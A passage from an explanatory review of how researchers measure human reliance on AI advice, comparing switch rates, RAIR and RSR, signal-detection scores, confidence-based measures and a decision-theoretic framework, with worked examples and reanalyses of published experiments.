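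Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In the experiments with the simulated AI, people who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and a 10-second pause without any explanation was enough to reduce over-reliance at high trust. Comparing the groups only at moments of low or high trust can also mislead, because the explanations may change how trust develops. After the first few problems, the people with low trust in one group may differ from those in the other.

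### Inferring switches from a control group

Researchers can estimate a switch rate from a one-answer design if a separate group answers the same questions without AI. Berger and colleagues needed such estimates because they combined ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, fake videos and hotel reviews, and four of these had no first answers. For each case, they took the share of the control group that disagreed with the AI as the potential for change. The actual change was the difference between the two groups' decisions. In terms of agreement, their estimate is

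inferred acceptance = (agreement with AI advice − agreement without it) / (1 − agreement without it).

Suppose the 100 decisions in the worked example came from people who saw the advice from the start, and that a control group agreed with the AI in 55 of 100 decisions. The estimate is then (0.78 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or 51%, the same as the switch rate.

The match holds only if the two groups are alike, which random assignment makes likely in large samples. The advice must also not lead anyone to reject the recommended answer when they would otherwise have given it, because the formula captures only the net change. If the advice led 30 participants to adopt the recommended answer and seven to abandon it, the net change would still be 23, but the true switch rate would be 30/45, or 67%.

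Estimates for single cases can be very noisy. In the hotel review dataset, five people in the control group judged each review. If three of them agree with the AI and four out of five people who received advice do, the estimate is 50%. If one of those four had disagreed with the AI, the estimate would be zero.

Berger and colleagues also set the estimate to zero when the whole control group already agreed with the AI, and when people with advice agreed less than the control group. The first rule lowers the average by counting cases with no opposing advice to accept. The second raises it, because chance differences in favor of the advice still count while those against it become zeros. It is hard to tell which effect is larger without the data for each case.

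Another assumption is that people respond to advice the same way however often they receive it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* models a judge who responds more strongly to recommendations after seeing them in a larger share of cases. If real judges behave this way, an experiment that gives advice on every case would overestimate how strongly judges respond in a court that uses the algorithm only occasionally.

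Berger and colleagues combined observed and inferred switches across all ten datasets and found that people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Weighting these rates by their figures for how often each kind of disagreement occurred gives an overall switch rate of about 29%. People evidently discount advice from AI systems, as they do advice from other people.

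### What a change of answer can mean

Asking for a first answer may itself make people discount the advice, because they have committed to a position. Berger and colleagues provide some indirect evidence in proposing an alternative to AI advice, where a person and an AI answer independently and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person chose the correct answer 71% of the time without seeing any advice. People who had made the mistake themselves and then saw the correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time.

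Commitment could explain this difference, but so could selection. Someone who has already got a case wrong is more likely to find its wrong answer convincing than someone new to the case. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to randomly assign people to answer once or twice, and include a control group to measure how often people get each case wrong without advice.

Other questions in an experiment can also affect switching. Bhattacharya and colleagues ran extra sessions in which participants estimated the AI's accuracy before deciding whether to switch, rather than at the end. This significantly changed switch rates, but the researchers also paid participants in these sessions for accurate estimates, so the timing may not be the only cause. Srinivasan and Thomason checked whether asking for trust ratings changed how people relied on the AI, but found no effect.

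Whether people switch may also depend more on their own doubts than on the advice. In the lie-detection study, participants rated their confidence before they knew that an AI was involved. For each additional 10 points of confidence on a scale of 0 to 100, they were about three percentage points less likely to switch. They were also more likely to switch on transcripts they found difficult. It is sensible to switch more when unsure, but this means that harder questions can raise the switch rate even if people's view of the AI stays the same.

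Some people would have changed their answers without any advice. The radiologists in the MRI study changed about 6% of their diagnoses, and only about half of these changes were toward the AI's answer. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, the other changes were away from an answer the AI shared, which is hard to explain as following advice. The problem is greater when more time passes between answers. In one of the studies that Berger and colleagues reanalyzed, doctors diagnosed the same colonoscopy videos at least two weeks apart, first without the AI's diagnosis and then with it. Doctors who would have changed their diagnosis the second time anyway could appear to be responding to the AI.

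A group that answers twice without advice would show how often people change their answers on a second look. If they change 10% of them, four or five of the 23 switches in the worked example would have happened without the advice.

The switch rate also leaves out cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, although the advice may still affect the person, for instance by making them more confident in a shared mistake. Campagner and colleagues therefore ask for confidence ratings before and after the advice, and treat a fall in confidence as a good sign when both the person and the AI are wrong.

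Most two-answer experiments also show the advice to everyone, so they can't measure how often people would ask for it. In some rounds of the city manager experiment, participants had to take an extra step to get advice from a personal AI, and some never tried. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe a lie-detection experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which only a minority of people chose to consult an AI, but those who did almost always followed its advice. A switch rate calculated only from the people who consulted the AI would suggest heavy reliance, even though most participants did not use it.

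Finally, neither agreement nor switching shows whether people were right to follow the advice. In the worked example, 15 of the 23 switches corrected a mistake and eight introduced one. If eight had corrected a mistake and 15 had introduced one, the agreement rate would still be 78% and the switch rate 51%, but participants would end up with 58 correct answers instead of 72. In the lie-detection study, when the AI's accuracy was hidden, participants switched at similar rates with the worst advisor (22% of decisions) and the best (25%), but their accuracy fell from 30% to 25% with the worst and rose from 37% to 48% with the best.

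## Scores for appropriate reliance

The three-digit codes used for the 100 decisions (first answer, advice, final answer) also show whether people were right to follow the advice. The example contained six of the eight possible patterns. In the two missing patterns, the person abandons an answer that matches the AI's advice, changing either from a wrong answer to the right one (001) or from the right answer to a wrong one (110).

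Raees and Papangelis found that researchers label these patterns in three ways.

| Pattern | Decisions in the example | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| 001 | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| 010 | 10 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
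| 011 | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| 100 | 8 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| 101 | 12 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| 110 | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| 111 | 45 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view uses the broader definition of over-reliance, which ignores the person's first answer. The appropriateness view uses the narrower definition from Schemmer and colleagues, so it covers only the four patterns in which exactly one of the two, the person or the AI, started out right. Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed the dominance view in 2023 to describe how technology sways people's decisions, for better or worse. Their labels "beneficial" and "detrimental" refer to whether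 the final answer was right. "Over-reliance" means any switch to the AI's answer, so "beneficial over-reliance" means correcting a mistake by taking the AI's advice, which most other researchers would call appropriate.

Only two of the 22 papers in the review took the dominance view. Sixteen papers reported the accuracy of final answers, the most common measure. Thirteen reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. Ten reported RAIR, nine reported RSR, eight each reported agreement and switch rates, and five reported accuracy after initial disagreement. Twenty of the studies recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most of the evidence behind these scores therefore comes from laypeople doing unfamiliar tasks with little at stake.

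### Formulas and denominators

RAIR is the share of initial mistakes that people correct by following correct advice. RSR is the share of correct first answers that they keep when the advice is wrong. If *N*011 is the number of decisions with the pattern 011, and so on, then in the example

RAIR = *N*011 / (*N*011 + *N*010) = 15/25 = 60%,

RSR = *N*101 / (*N*101 + *N*100) = 12/20 = 60%.

Accuracy after initial disagreement combines the two:

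accuracy after disagreement = correct final answers after disagreement / all initial disagreements = 27/45 = 60%.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, also use an "appropriate reliance ratio," which compares how often people switch to correct advice with how often they switch to wrong advice:

appropriate reliance ratio = RAIR / (1 − RSR) = 0.60/0.40 = 1.5.

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often.

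Over-reliance and under-reliance have no such agreed formulas. In their review, Raees and Papangelis list formulas for both that divide by all initial disagreements, a third version alongside those of the traditional and appropriateness views.

| Cases in the denominator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Every case of wrong advice (for over-reliance) or correct advice (for under-reliance) | 18/30 = 60% | 10/70 = 14% |
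| Only cases where the person started out right and the advice was wrong, or the reverse | 8/20 = 40% | 10/25 = 40% |
| All initial disagreements | 8/45 = 18% | 10/45 = 22% |

Depending on how the rates are calculated, over-reliance in the same 100 decisions can therefore be four times as common as under-reliance, equally common or slightly less common. The 60% figure measures how often an AI's mistake ends up in the final decision. It includes the 10 cases in which the person had already made the same mistake, so 40% is a better measure of how often the AI misled people. Dividing by all disagreements is harder to justify, because the result depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on how people respond. A more accurate AI would lower this over-reliance rate even if each mistake misled people just as often.

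### Why RAIR and RSR belong together

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. A high value of either score alone is therefore not evidence of good judgment.

Accuracy after disagreement doesn't solve this problem. If the participants in the example had always followed the AI, they would have been right in 25 of the 45 disagreements (56%), close to the 60% they achieved. If the AI had been right in 40 of the 45, they could have scored 89% by always following it.

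Schemmer and colleagues propose a stricter test, which counts reliance as appropriate only if people with advice do better than both the people alone and the AI alone. The participants in the example pass because they get 72 answers right with advice, compared with 65 on their own and 70 for the AI. They finish 2 ahead of the AI because the 12 correct answers they kept when it was wrong outnumber the 10 correct suggestions they rejected.

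Whether people's reliance counts as appropriate also depends on which AI they use. Suppose RAIR and RSR are still 60%, but the AI is right in 40 of the 45 disagreements. People would then keep three correct answers against wrong advice but reject 16 correct suggestions. They would do worse than the AI alone, so the same behavior would no longer count as appropriate reliance.

### Willingness and discrimination

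Signal detection theory, from which the alarm researchers took their threshold *c*, offers a way to read the two scores together. Treat a switch to correct advice as a hit and a switch to wrong advice as a false alarm. The hit rate is then RAIR and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR. The ability to tell good advice from bad is

*d*′ = *z*(RAIR) − *z*(1 − RSR),

where *z* again converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A *d*′ of zero means that people switch equally often to good and bad advice. Willingness to follow is measured separately by *c*, which is lower for people who switch more readily.

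In the example, *d*′ is 0.51 and *c* is 0. Two other groups could have exactly the same *d*′:

| Group | RAIR | RSR | Appropriate reliance ratio | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 37% | 80% | 1.84 | 0.51 |
| Participants in the example | 60% | 60% | 1.50 | 0.51 |
| Trusting | 80% | 37% | 1.27 | 0.51 |

All three groups are equally good at recognizing bad advice, but the wary group switches less. A researcher who reported only RSR would therefore conclude that the wary group was much better at resisting bad advice. The appropriate reliance ratio also rises as people become more reluctant to switch, so an intervention that only made people suspicious of the AI could appear to improve their judgment.

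The *d*′ calculation assumes that people's impressions of good and bad advice follow normal curves with equal spread, which may not be true. Hits and false alarms also come from different questions, since a hit requires a wrong first answer and a false alarm requires a right one. Someone who knows when they are guessing can therefore get a high *d*′ without examining the advice, by switching on those questions and keeping their other answers.

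### Explanations

Schemmer and colleagues used RAIR and RSR to test whether explanations help people use advice. Participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. Of the 199 people in the analysis, 100 saw only the verdict, and 99 also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the verdict.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighting |
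|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice (RAIR) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Switched to wrong advice (1 − RSR) | 28.1% | 30.6% |
| Kept correct answer (RSR) | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Change in accuracy after advice | −1.6 points | +2.5 points |

The verdict-only group had an RSR of about 72% because people kept most of their answers, whether the advice was correct or wrong. They switched to correct advice barely more often than to wrong advice, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Schemmer and colleagues instead interpret the RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice.

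Highlighting raised RAIR by nine percentage points (*p* = 0.05) without significantly changing RSR. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people had therefore not just become more willing to follow the AI, which would also have lowered RSR. The nonsignificant result is weak support for this, because the study could have missed a modest fall in RSR. The change in accuracy is better evidence. The group with highlighting gained more accuracy from the advice than the group without it (*p* = 0.02). Following the AI more often without any judgment would not have made people more accurate, because the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was right exactly half the time.

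The benefit was small in practice. Participants with highlighting got 56.3% of their final answers right, compared with about 50% for guessing. They did not do significantly better than people working alone, so they failed the researchers' test of appropriate reliance.

In the experiment, people who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. One would expect this if trust made people more willing to follow advice but no better at judging it.

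### Few cases of wrong advice

The AI in the hotel review experiment was normally 86% accurate. Schemmer and colleagues made it right only half the time because RSR is calculated from cases in which the advice is wrong and the person starts out right. These cases become scarce as AI improves. If an AI is right 95% of the time and people are right half the time, 1,000 decisions will include only about 25 of them. With the 20 cases in the example, an RSR of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%, if the decisions are independent. Adding more wrong advice provides enough cases, but people may respond differently to an AI that is wrong so often.

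The problem is worse when researchers calculate a separate RSR for each person. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied whether people who overestimate their competence make worse use of AI advice. The 249 participants answered two batches of six logical reasoning questions, and the AI was right four times and wrong twice in each batch. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right. The researchers grouped them by whether their estimate for the first batch was too low, accurate or too high.

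| Estimate of own score | Switch rate | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 50% | 65% | 67% | 65% |
| Accurate | 53% | 58% | 41% | 53% |
| Too high | 32% | 27% | 27% | 28% |

He et al. conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. This group's low switch rate and RAIR support that conclusion, but its average RSR of only 27% is puzzling, because people who stick to their own answers should keep most of the correct ones.

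The way the researchers formed the groups may explain part of this. They sorted people by comparing each person's estimate with their actual score on the same six questions used to calculate RAIR and RSR. Someone who happened to reject good advice and accept bad advice would get a low score, so their estimate would be more likely to be too high. Overestimators would then have low RAIR and RSR even if overconfidence had no effect on how people use advice.

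The small number of cases could also affect the results, because with two pieces of wrong advice per batch, a person's RSR can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If the person initially got both questions wrong, RSR is undefined (0/0), and the researcher has to exclude that person or choose a value. Choosing zero would lower the average most for weak performers, who have the fewest correct initial answers. In this study, 73% of the lowest-scoring quarter overestimated their score, compared with 11% of the highest-scoring quarter.

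He and colleagues also gave about half of the participants a tutorial between the two batches, which showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Among the 50 overestimators who took it, average RAIR rose from 24% to 36% and RSR from 29% to 52%. Among the 37 underestimators, RAIR fell from 68% to 45% and RSR from 72% to 30%. The researchers suggest that the tutorial helped the overestimators but made some of the others overconfident or averse to using the AI.

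Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. People selected for unusually poor or unusually good results in one batch tend to score closer to the average in the next, with or without a tutorial. It is more reliable to compare everyone randomly assigned to the tutorial with everyone who was not. That comparison showed no significant effect on any score at the strict threshold the researchers had set.

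### Interventions for language models

Bo and colleagues compared three ways of changing a language model's advice so that people use it better. They recruited 400 people and analyzed data from 397. Each person answered two reasoning questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars. They responded to each task before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers generated the advice beforehand and showed good and bad advice at equal rates.

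A control group saw the ordinary advice. The other groups saw it with a reminder to verify the information, with highlighting on the words about which the model was least certain, or with the reasoning but not the final answer. These are the results for the LSAT questions, with *d*′ calculated from the RAIR and RSR of each group:

| Advice | RAIR | RSR | Appropriate reliance ratio | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
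| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 | 0.53 |

Highlighting uncertain words and withholding the answer both significantly raised RSR. They also seemed to make people reject more good advice, although the drops in RAIR were not significant. Only the reminder significantly improved the appropriate reliance ratio (*p* = 0.04).

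That result is surprising because the reminder was identical for good and bad advice, so it didn't indicate which to reject. The reminder may have prompted people to check the reasoning, or the result may be due to chance. Bo and colleagues tested the ratio in 12 comparisons with the control group, counting both tasks and three ways of scoring the bean estimates, and this was the only one with a *p*-value below 0.05. A test with more than two LSAT questions would help to distinguish between these explanations.

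The bean estimates show how much depends on the definition of reliance when people can move part of the way toward the advice. Bo and colleagues tried three thresholds for weight of advice. For the control group, the same answers gave very different scores:

| What counts as relying on the advice | RAIR | RSR | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost any move toward it | 91% | 15% | 1.07 |
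| Moving more than halfway | 80% | 39% | 1.32 |
| Adopting it almost completely | 47% | 68% | 1.45 |

These participants look gullible under the loosest definition and cautious under the strictest. No intervention significantly improved the ratio under any of the three definitions, but under the loosest one, withholding the answer lowered RAIR from 91% to 67% and raised RSR from 15% to 43%. Participants in this group had to do the last step of the calculation themselves to learn what the model recommended, and some may not have bothered.

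The participants also had an unusual reason to switch answers, because they could earn one bonus for a correct first answer and another for a correct final answer. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that some may have given two different answers to improve their chances of earning at least one bonus.

### More than two options

When a question has two options, a disagreement means that either the person or the AI is right, but on an LSAT question with five options, they can disagree and both be wrong. The three-digit code doesn't distinguish this case from a shared mistake, since the code begins with 00 in both cases.

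The questions in He et al.'s study had four options, so a person and the AI could disagree and both be wrong. He et al. leave these cases out of RAIR and RSR but include them in accuracy after disagreement. A person can get such a case right only by switching to an option that neither had picked. Accuracy after disagreement can therefore be lower than both RAIR and RSR, which is impossible with two options.

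Bo and colleagues count people as correctly self-reliant when they keep their own wrong answer instead of adopting the AI's wrong answer, because switching would not have helped. This is reasonable if the aim is to discourage pointless switching, but it changes what RSR measures. People's first answers to the LSAT questions were wrong 64% of the time, so these cases probably make up a large part of the RSR in that experiment. That RSR is therefore not comparable with the one in the hotel review experiment, which counts only correct answers that people kept.

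The coding is also ambiguous when someone first answers correctly, receives wrong advice and switches to a third option that is also wrong. This is coded 100, which counts as reliance on the AI under the appropriateness view, even though the person didn't take its advice. To avoid this, researchers need to record which option the person chose as well as whether it was correct.

### Cases where the person and the AI agree

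Like the switch rate, RAIR and RSR leave out the example's 55 decisions where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Both were wrong in ten of these, and the AI's agreement may have discouraged people from reconsidering.

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), include these cases by using changes in people's confidence. Their score is

appropriate reliance = (*N*011 + *N*101 + *N*001 + *N*000↓ + *N*111↑) / *N*,

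where *N* is the number of all decisions, *N*000↓ counts the shared mistakes after which confidence fell, and *N*111↑ counts the shared correct answers after which it rose. The idea is that good use of a second opinion should make people more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong.

Cabitza and colleagues applied the score to six diagnostic studies with more than 300 medical professionals, who interpreted knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart recordings and three kinds of endoscopy images. Appropriate reliance averaged 28% across the studies, within the 20% to 30% range they classify as poor. It ranged from 17% for the heart recordings to 39% for the X-rays.

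The 28% score doesn't mean that clinicians misused the advice in 72% of cases, and AI advice in fact raised their average accuracy by a few percentage points. The score depends partly on changes in confidence. In the example, 27 of the 100 decisions would count toward the score whatever happened to people's confidence, and another 55 would count only if confidence moved in the right direction, so the score could be anywhere from 27% to 82%. Clinicians who are already certain of a correct diagnosis can't become more confident when the AI agrees, so these cases count as failures. A doctor who was always right and always certain would score zero with a perfect AI.

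Cabitza and colleagues also measure two biases, using only the patterns in which the person and the AI started out differently:

automation bias = ln{[*N*100 / (*N* − *N*100)] / [*N*101 / (*N* − *N*101)]},

self-anchoring bias = ln{[*N*010 / (*N* − *N*010)] / [*N*011 / (*N* − *N*011)]}.

Automation bias compares how often people who received wrong advice gave up a correct answer with how often they kept it. Self-anchoring bias compares how often people who received correct advice kept a wrong answer with how often they corrected it. A negative value means the mistake was less common than the correct response. In the example, automation bias is −0.45 and self-anchoring bias is −0.46. Campagner and colleagues build the same two ratios from the labels of the dominance view, with "detrimental over-reliance" as the mistake in the first and "detrimental self-reliance" in the second.

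Across the six medical studies, automation bias was clearly negative and self-anchoring bias positive. The paper gives two averages for each (−1.5 and −1.83 for automation bias, 0.7 and 0.56 for self-anchoring bias). Both sets of averages imply that clinicians gave up a correct answer at most about a fifth of the time and adopted correct advice a third of the time or slightly more. These rates are close to the 20% and 34% that Berger and colleagues found in their ten datasets.

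Cabitza and colleagues conclude that ignoring good advice is a bigger obstacle in medicine than following bad advice, and that the usual concern with over-reliance is too narrow. But a low overall rate of switching could explain why the clinicians made more of one mistake than the other. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer only 28% of the time, and people who rarely switch will ignore most good advice along with the bad.

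Reluctance to switch is also not necessarily a mistake. It was strongest among the radiologists reading knee scans. Campagner and colleagues put the odds that these radiologists would keep a wrong diagnosis rather than correct it at about seven to one. But the radiologists were almost as accurate as their AI, so if they could not tell which of its suggestions were good, ignoring all of them would have led to about one fewer correct diagnosis per 100 than following them all.

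## Measuring reliance against a rational decision-maker

RSR counts every switch from a right answer to a wrong one as a failure, even if nobody with the same information could have known the advice was wrong. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) illustrates the problem with weather forecasts. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely has decided well, even if the day turns out dry. Researchers should therefore compare the decision with the best response to the forecast rather than with the actual weather.

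In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Ziyang Guo and three colleagues make the same objection to case-by-case definitions of over-reliance, such as the one Raees and Papangelis use in their review. Under such a definition, someone who sensibly follows an AI more accurate than they are over-relies whenever its advice is wrong.

Judging in hindsight can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and people follow all of its advice except for five correct suggestions and one wrong one. They accept nine wrong suggestions and reject five correct ones, so over-reliance looks like the bigger problem. But they get 86 answers right, when they could have got 90 by always following the AI. The researchers point to several published experiments with this kind of contradiction.

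They also object that a case-by-case count gives all mistakes equal weight. Following an AI that was slightly less likely than the person to be right is a smaller error than following one that was almost certainly wrong.

### How the framework works

The framework compares real people with an imaginary decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information. To describe this decision-maker, researchers have to specify three things:

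- **Signals** are what the decision-maker sees in each case: the details of the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's advice. Explanations of the advice don't count separately, because a perfectly rational decision-maker would learn nothing new from them.
- **The prior** is what the decision-maker knows before seeing a case, including how often the person and the AI are right.
- **The payoff rule** gives a score to each decision, depending on what turns out to be true. The simplest rule gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one.

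In each case, the decision-maker either keeps the person's first answer or adopts the AI's. The reliance level is the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two differ, which is the same as the switch rate. The framework then compares four average scores:

- The **rational baseline** is the score of someone who knows the prior but doesn't look at individual cases. The best this person can do is to always follow the AI or always keep the first answer, whichever is more accurate overall.
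- The **rational benchmark** is the score of someone who looks at the signals in each case and chooses the answer with the higher expected payoff.
- The **constrained benchmark** is the best possible score for someone who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. This decision-maker ranks the cases by how much better the AI's answer is likely to be, and follows the AI in those at the top of the list.
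- The **observed score** is what the real person achieved.

The gap between the rational benchmark and the baseline is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. The framework expresses two kinds of loss as fractions of this gap:

reliance loss = (rational benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (rational benchmark − baseline),

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − observed score) / (rational benchmark − baseline).

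Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. In this framework, people over-rely if they follow the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would, and under-rely if they follow it less often. Over-reliance and under-reliance describe an overall rate, so a single decision can't be an instance of either.

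Measuring reliance errors by the payoff they lose avoids exaggerating unimportant ones. For example, if the person and the AI are both guessing, every reliance level gives the same expected score, so it doesn't matter how far someone is from the "right" level.

### The 45 disagreements

In the running example of 100 decisions, participants disagreed with the AI 45 times. The AI was right in 25 of these cases and the participants in 20. If the available information revealed the right answer every time, a rational decision-maker would get all 45 right, compared with 25 for someone who always followed the AI.

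The participants followed the AI 23 times. At that rate, they could have got at most 43 answers correct, by following 23 of the 25 correct suggestions and keeping their own answer in the other 22 cases, where two of their answers would be wrong. They got 27 correct, so they lost two correct answers by following the AI at the wrong rate and 16 by following it in the wrong cases. These losses are 0.1 and 0.8 of the possible gain of 20 correct answers.

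The framework's benchmark requires only the best use of whatever information people had, which is much weaker than assuming that the information reveals the answer. Suppose instead that the information only separates 20 cases where the AI's answer looks credible from 25 where it looks doubtful. The AI is right in 15 of the credible cases and 10 of the doubtful ones. The best policy is to follow the AI only when its answer looks credible, which gives 15 correct answers in each group, or 30 in total.

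| | Information reveals the answer | Information only separates credible from doubtful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (always follow the AI) | 25 | 25 |
| Observed score | 27 | 27 |
| Constrained benchmark (23 follows) | 43 | 29.4 |
| Rational benchmark | 45 | 30 |
| Answers lost by following at the wrong rate | 2 | 0.6 |
| Answers lost by following in the wrong cases | 16 | 2.4 |
| Number of times a rational person would follow | 25 | 20 |

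Participants were only three answers short of the best result possible with the limited information, instead of 18. Their behavior is the same, but the diagnosis changes from slight under-reliance (following the AI 23 times instead of 25) to slight over-reliance (23 times instead of 20).

The example also pools all participants, while the framework evaluates each person at their own reliance level and then averages the scores. Pooling can hide mistakes. If one person always follows the AI and another never does, their combined rate may look sensible.

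People can have a low discrimination loss without being able to recognize bad advice. There is only one way to follow the AI every time, so someone who does this has no discrimination loss, and their whole shortfall counts as reliance loss.

### Reanalyses of published experiments

Guo and his colleagues applied the framework to three experiments. In the first, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with different kinds of help from an AI. Lai and Tan found that people did better when the AI gave them more information, and best when they also learned how accurate it was. The reanalysis shows that participants would have done better by always following the AI, whatever help they had. The rational benchmark was only slightly above that baseline, so the experiment gave people almost no chance to improve on the AI. The framework divides the two losses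 by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, so a small gap also makes them hard to interpret.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues chose an AI about as accurate as their participants, which left more room for improvement. Participants answering LSAT questions with the AI did better than they or the AI did alone, but explanations of its advice didn't improve their performance further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Helping people recognize the AI's mistakes could therefore have improved their performance much more than making them generally warier of it.

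The third experiment, the re-arrest study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, used both one-answer and two-answer designs. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between them. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in an image classification experiment by Heliodoro Tejeda and colleagues. Answering first brought people's rate of following the AI closer to the ideal but made them worse at choosing when to follow it. The two-answer design may therefore change the behavior it measures, even when accuracy stays about the same.

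In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), Guo, Wu and colleagues later applied a related method to 5,524 people's judgments of whether videos were fake, collected by Matthew Groh and colleagues. Guo and Wu's team calculated how well a rational decision-maker could do after seeing only the AI's predictions, only people's unaided answers, or only the answers people gave with the AI's help. The AI's predictions provided about 65% of the improvement possible with all the recorded information, people's unaided answers 15%, and their answers with AI help 30%. Participants saw the AI's predictions but evidently failed to use much of the information in them.

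### How reliance limits accuracy

How often people follow an AI limits how accurate their final answers can be. Schoeffer and colleagues worked out these limits for questions with two options. They count every final answer that matches the advice as following it, so their measure is the agreement rate rather than the switch rate.

Suppose an AI is right in seven of ten cases and someone follows it seven times. They will get all ten answers right if they follow only the correct suggestions, but just four if they follow all three wrong suggestions and four of the correct ones. The table shows the range for other rates, along with the expected result for someone who can't tell good advice from bad.

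| Share of advice followed | Lowest possible accuracy | Expected accuracy without any discrimination | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 40% | 58% | 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 80% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The middle column follows from a simple formula. If the AI is right with probability *p* and people follow a share *A* of its advice without regard to whether it is right, then

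expected accuracy = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1) × *A*.

When the AI is right more than half the time, 2*p* − 1 is positive, so accuracy rises with *A*. Anything that makes people follow such an AI more often tends to make them more accurate, even if they get no better at judging its advice.

Two interventions can therefore reach the same accuracy in opposite ways. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow half of an AI's advice at random and get 50% of their answers right. One intervention makes them follow only 30% of the advice, and all the advice they follow is correct. Another makes them follow 90%, and the 10% they reject is all correct advice. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, but only the first group has learned to avoid the AI's mistakes.

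*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect with real participants. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one based on the technical details, with an explanation of each verdict.

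| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Correct final decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The extra information made people more accurate, but it also made them follow more of the wrong advice. By the formula above, following advice at random at each group's overall rate would have given accuracies of about 57.5% without the extra information and 62.1% with it, which accounts for 4.6 of the 5.1 percentage points gained. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same change in behavior would have raised accuracy by 0.6 points. Mishra and colleagues used the share of correct final decisions as their main measure of appropriate reliance, so the measure rose even though people became hardly any better at telling good advice from bad. Both groups would have been more accurate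 if they had always followed the AI.

Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as following an AI more often than it is right. This definition can conflict with the rational decision-maker framework. In the running example, the final answer matched the advice in 78 of 100 decisions and the AI was right in 70, so participants over-relied by this definition. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they followed it 23 times, although it was right 25 times. Under the framework, this is under-reliance if the information would have revealed the right answer. The results differ because the 78 matches include ten decisions in which participants had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice.

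Schoeffer and colleagues also score the quality of reliance on a scale from 0, the lowest accuracy possible given how often people follow the AI's advice, to 1, the highest. In an experiment by Han Liu, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, participants who saw static explanations scored 0.29. In a separate experiment by Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl, participants without explanations scored 0.53. These raw scores exaggerate the difference between the two groups, although Schoeffer and colleagues regard such scores as comparable even when the AIs differ in accuracy. Following advice at random would have scored about 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.43 in the second, so the first group did slightly worse than random and the second somewhat better.

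### What the comparison requires

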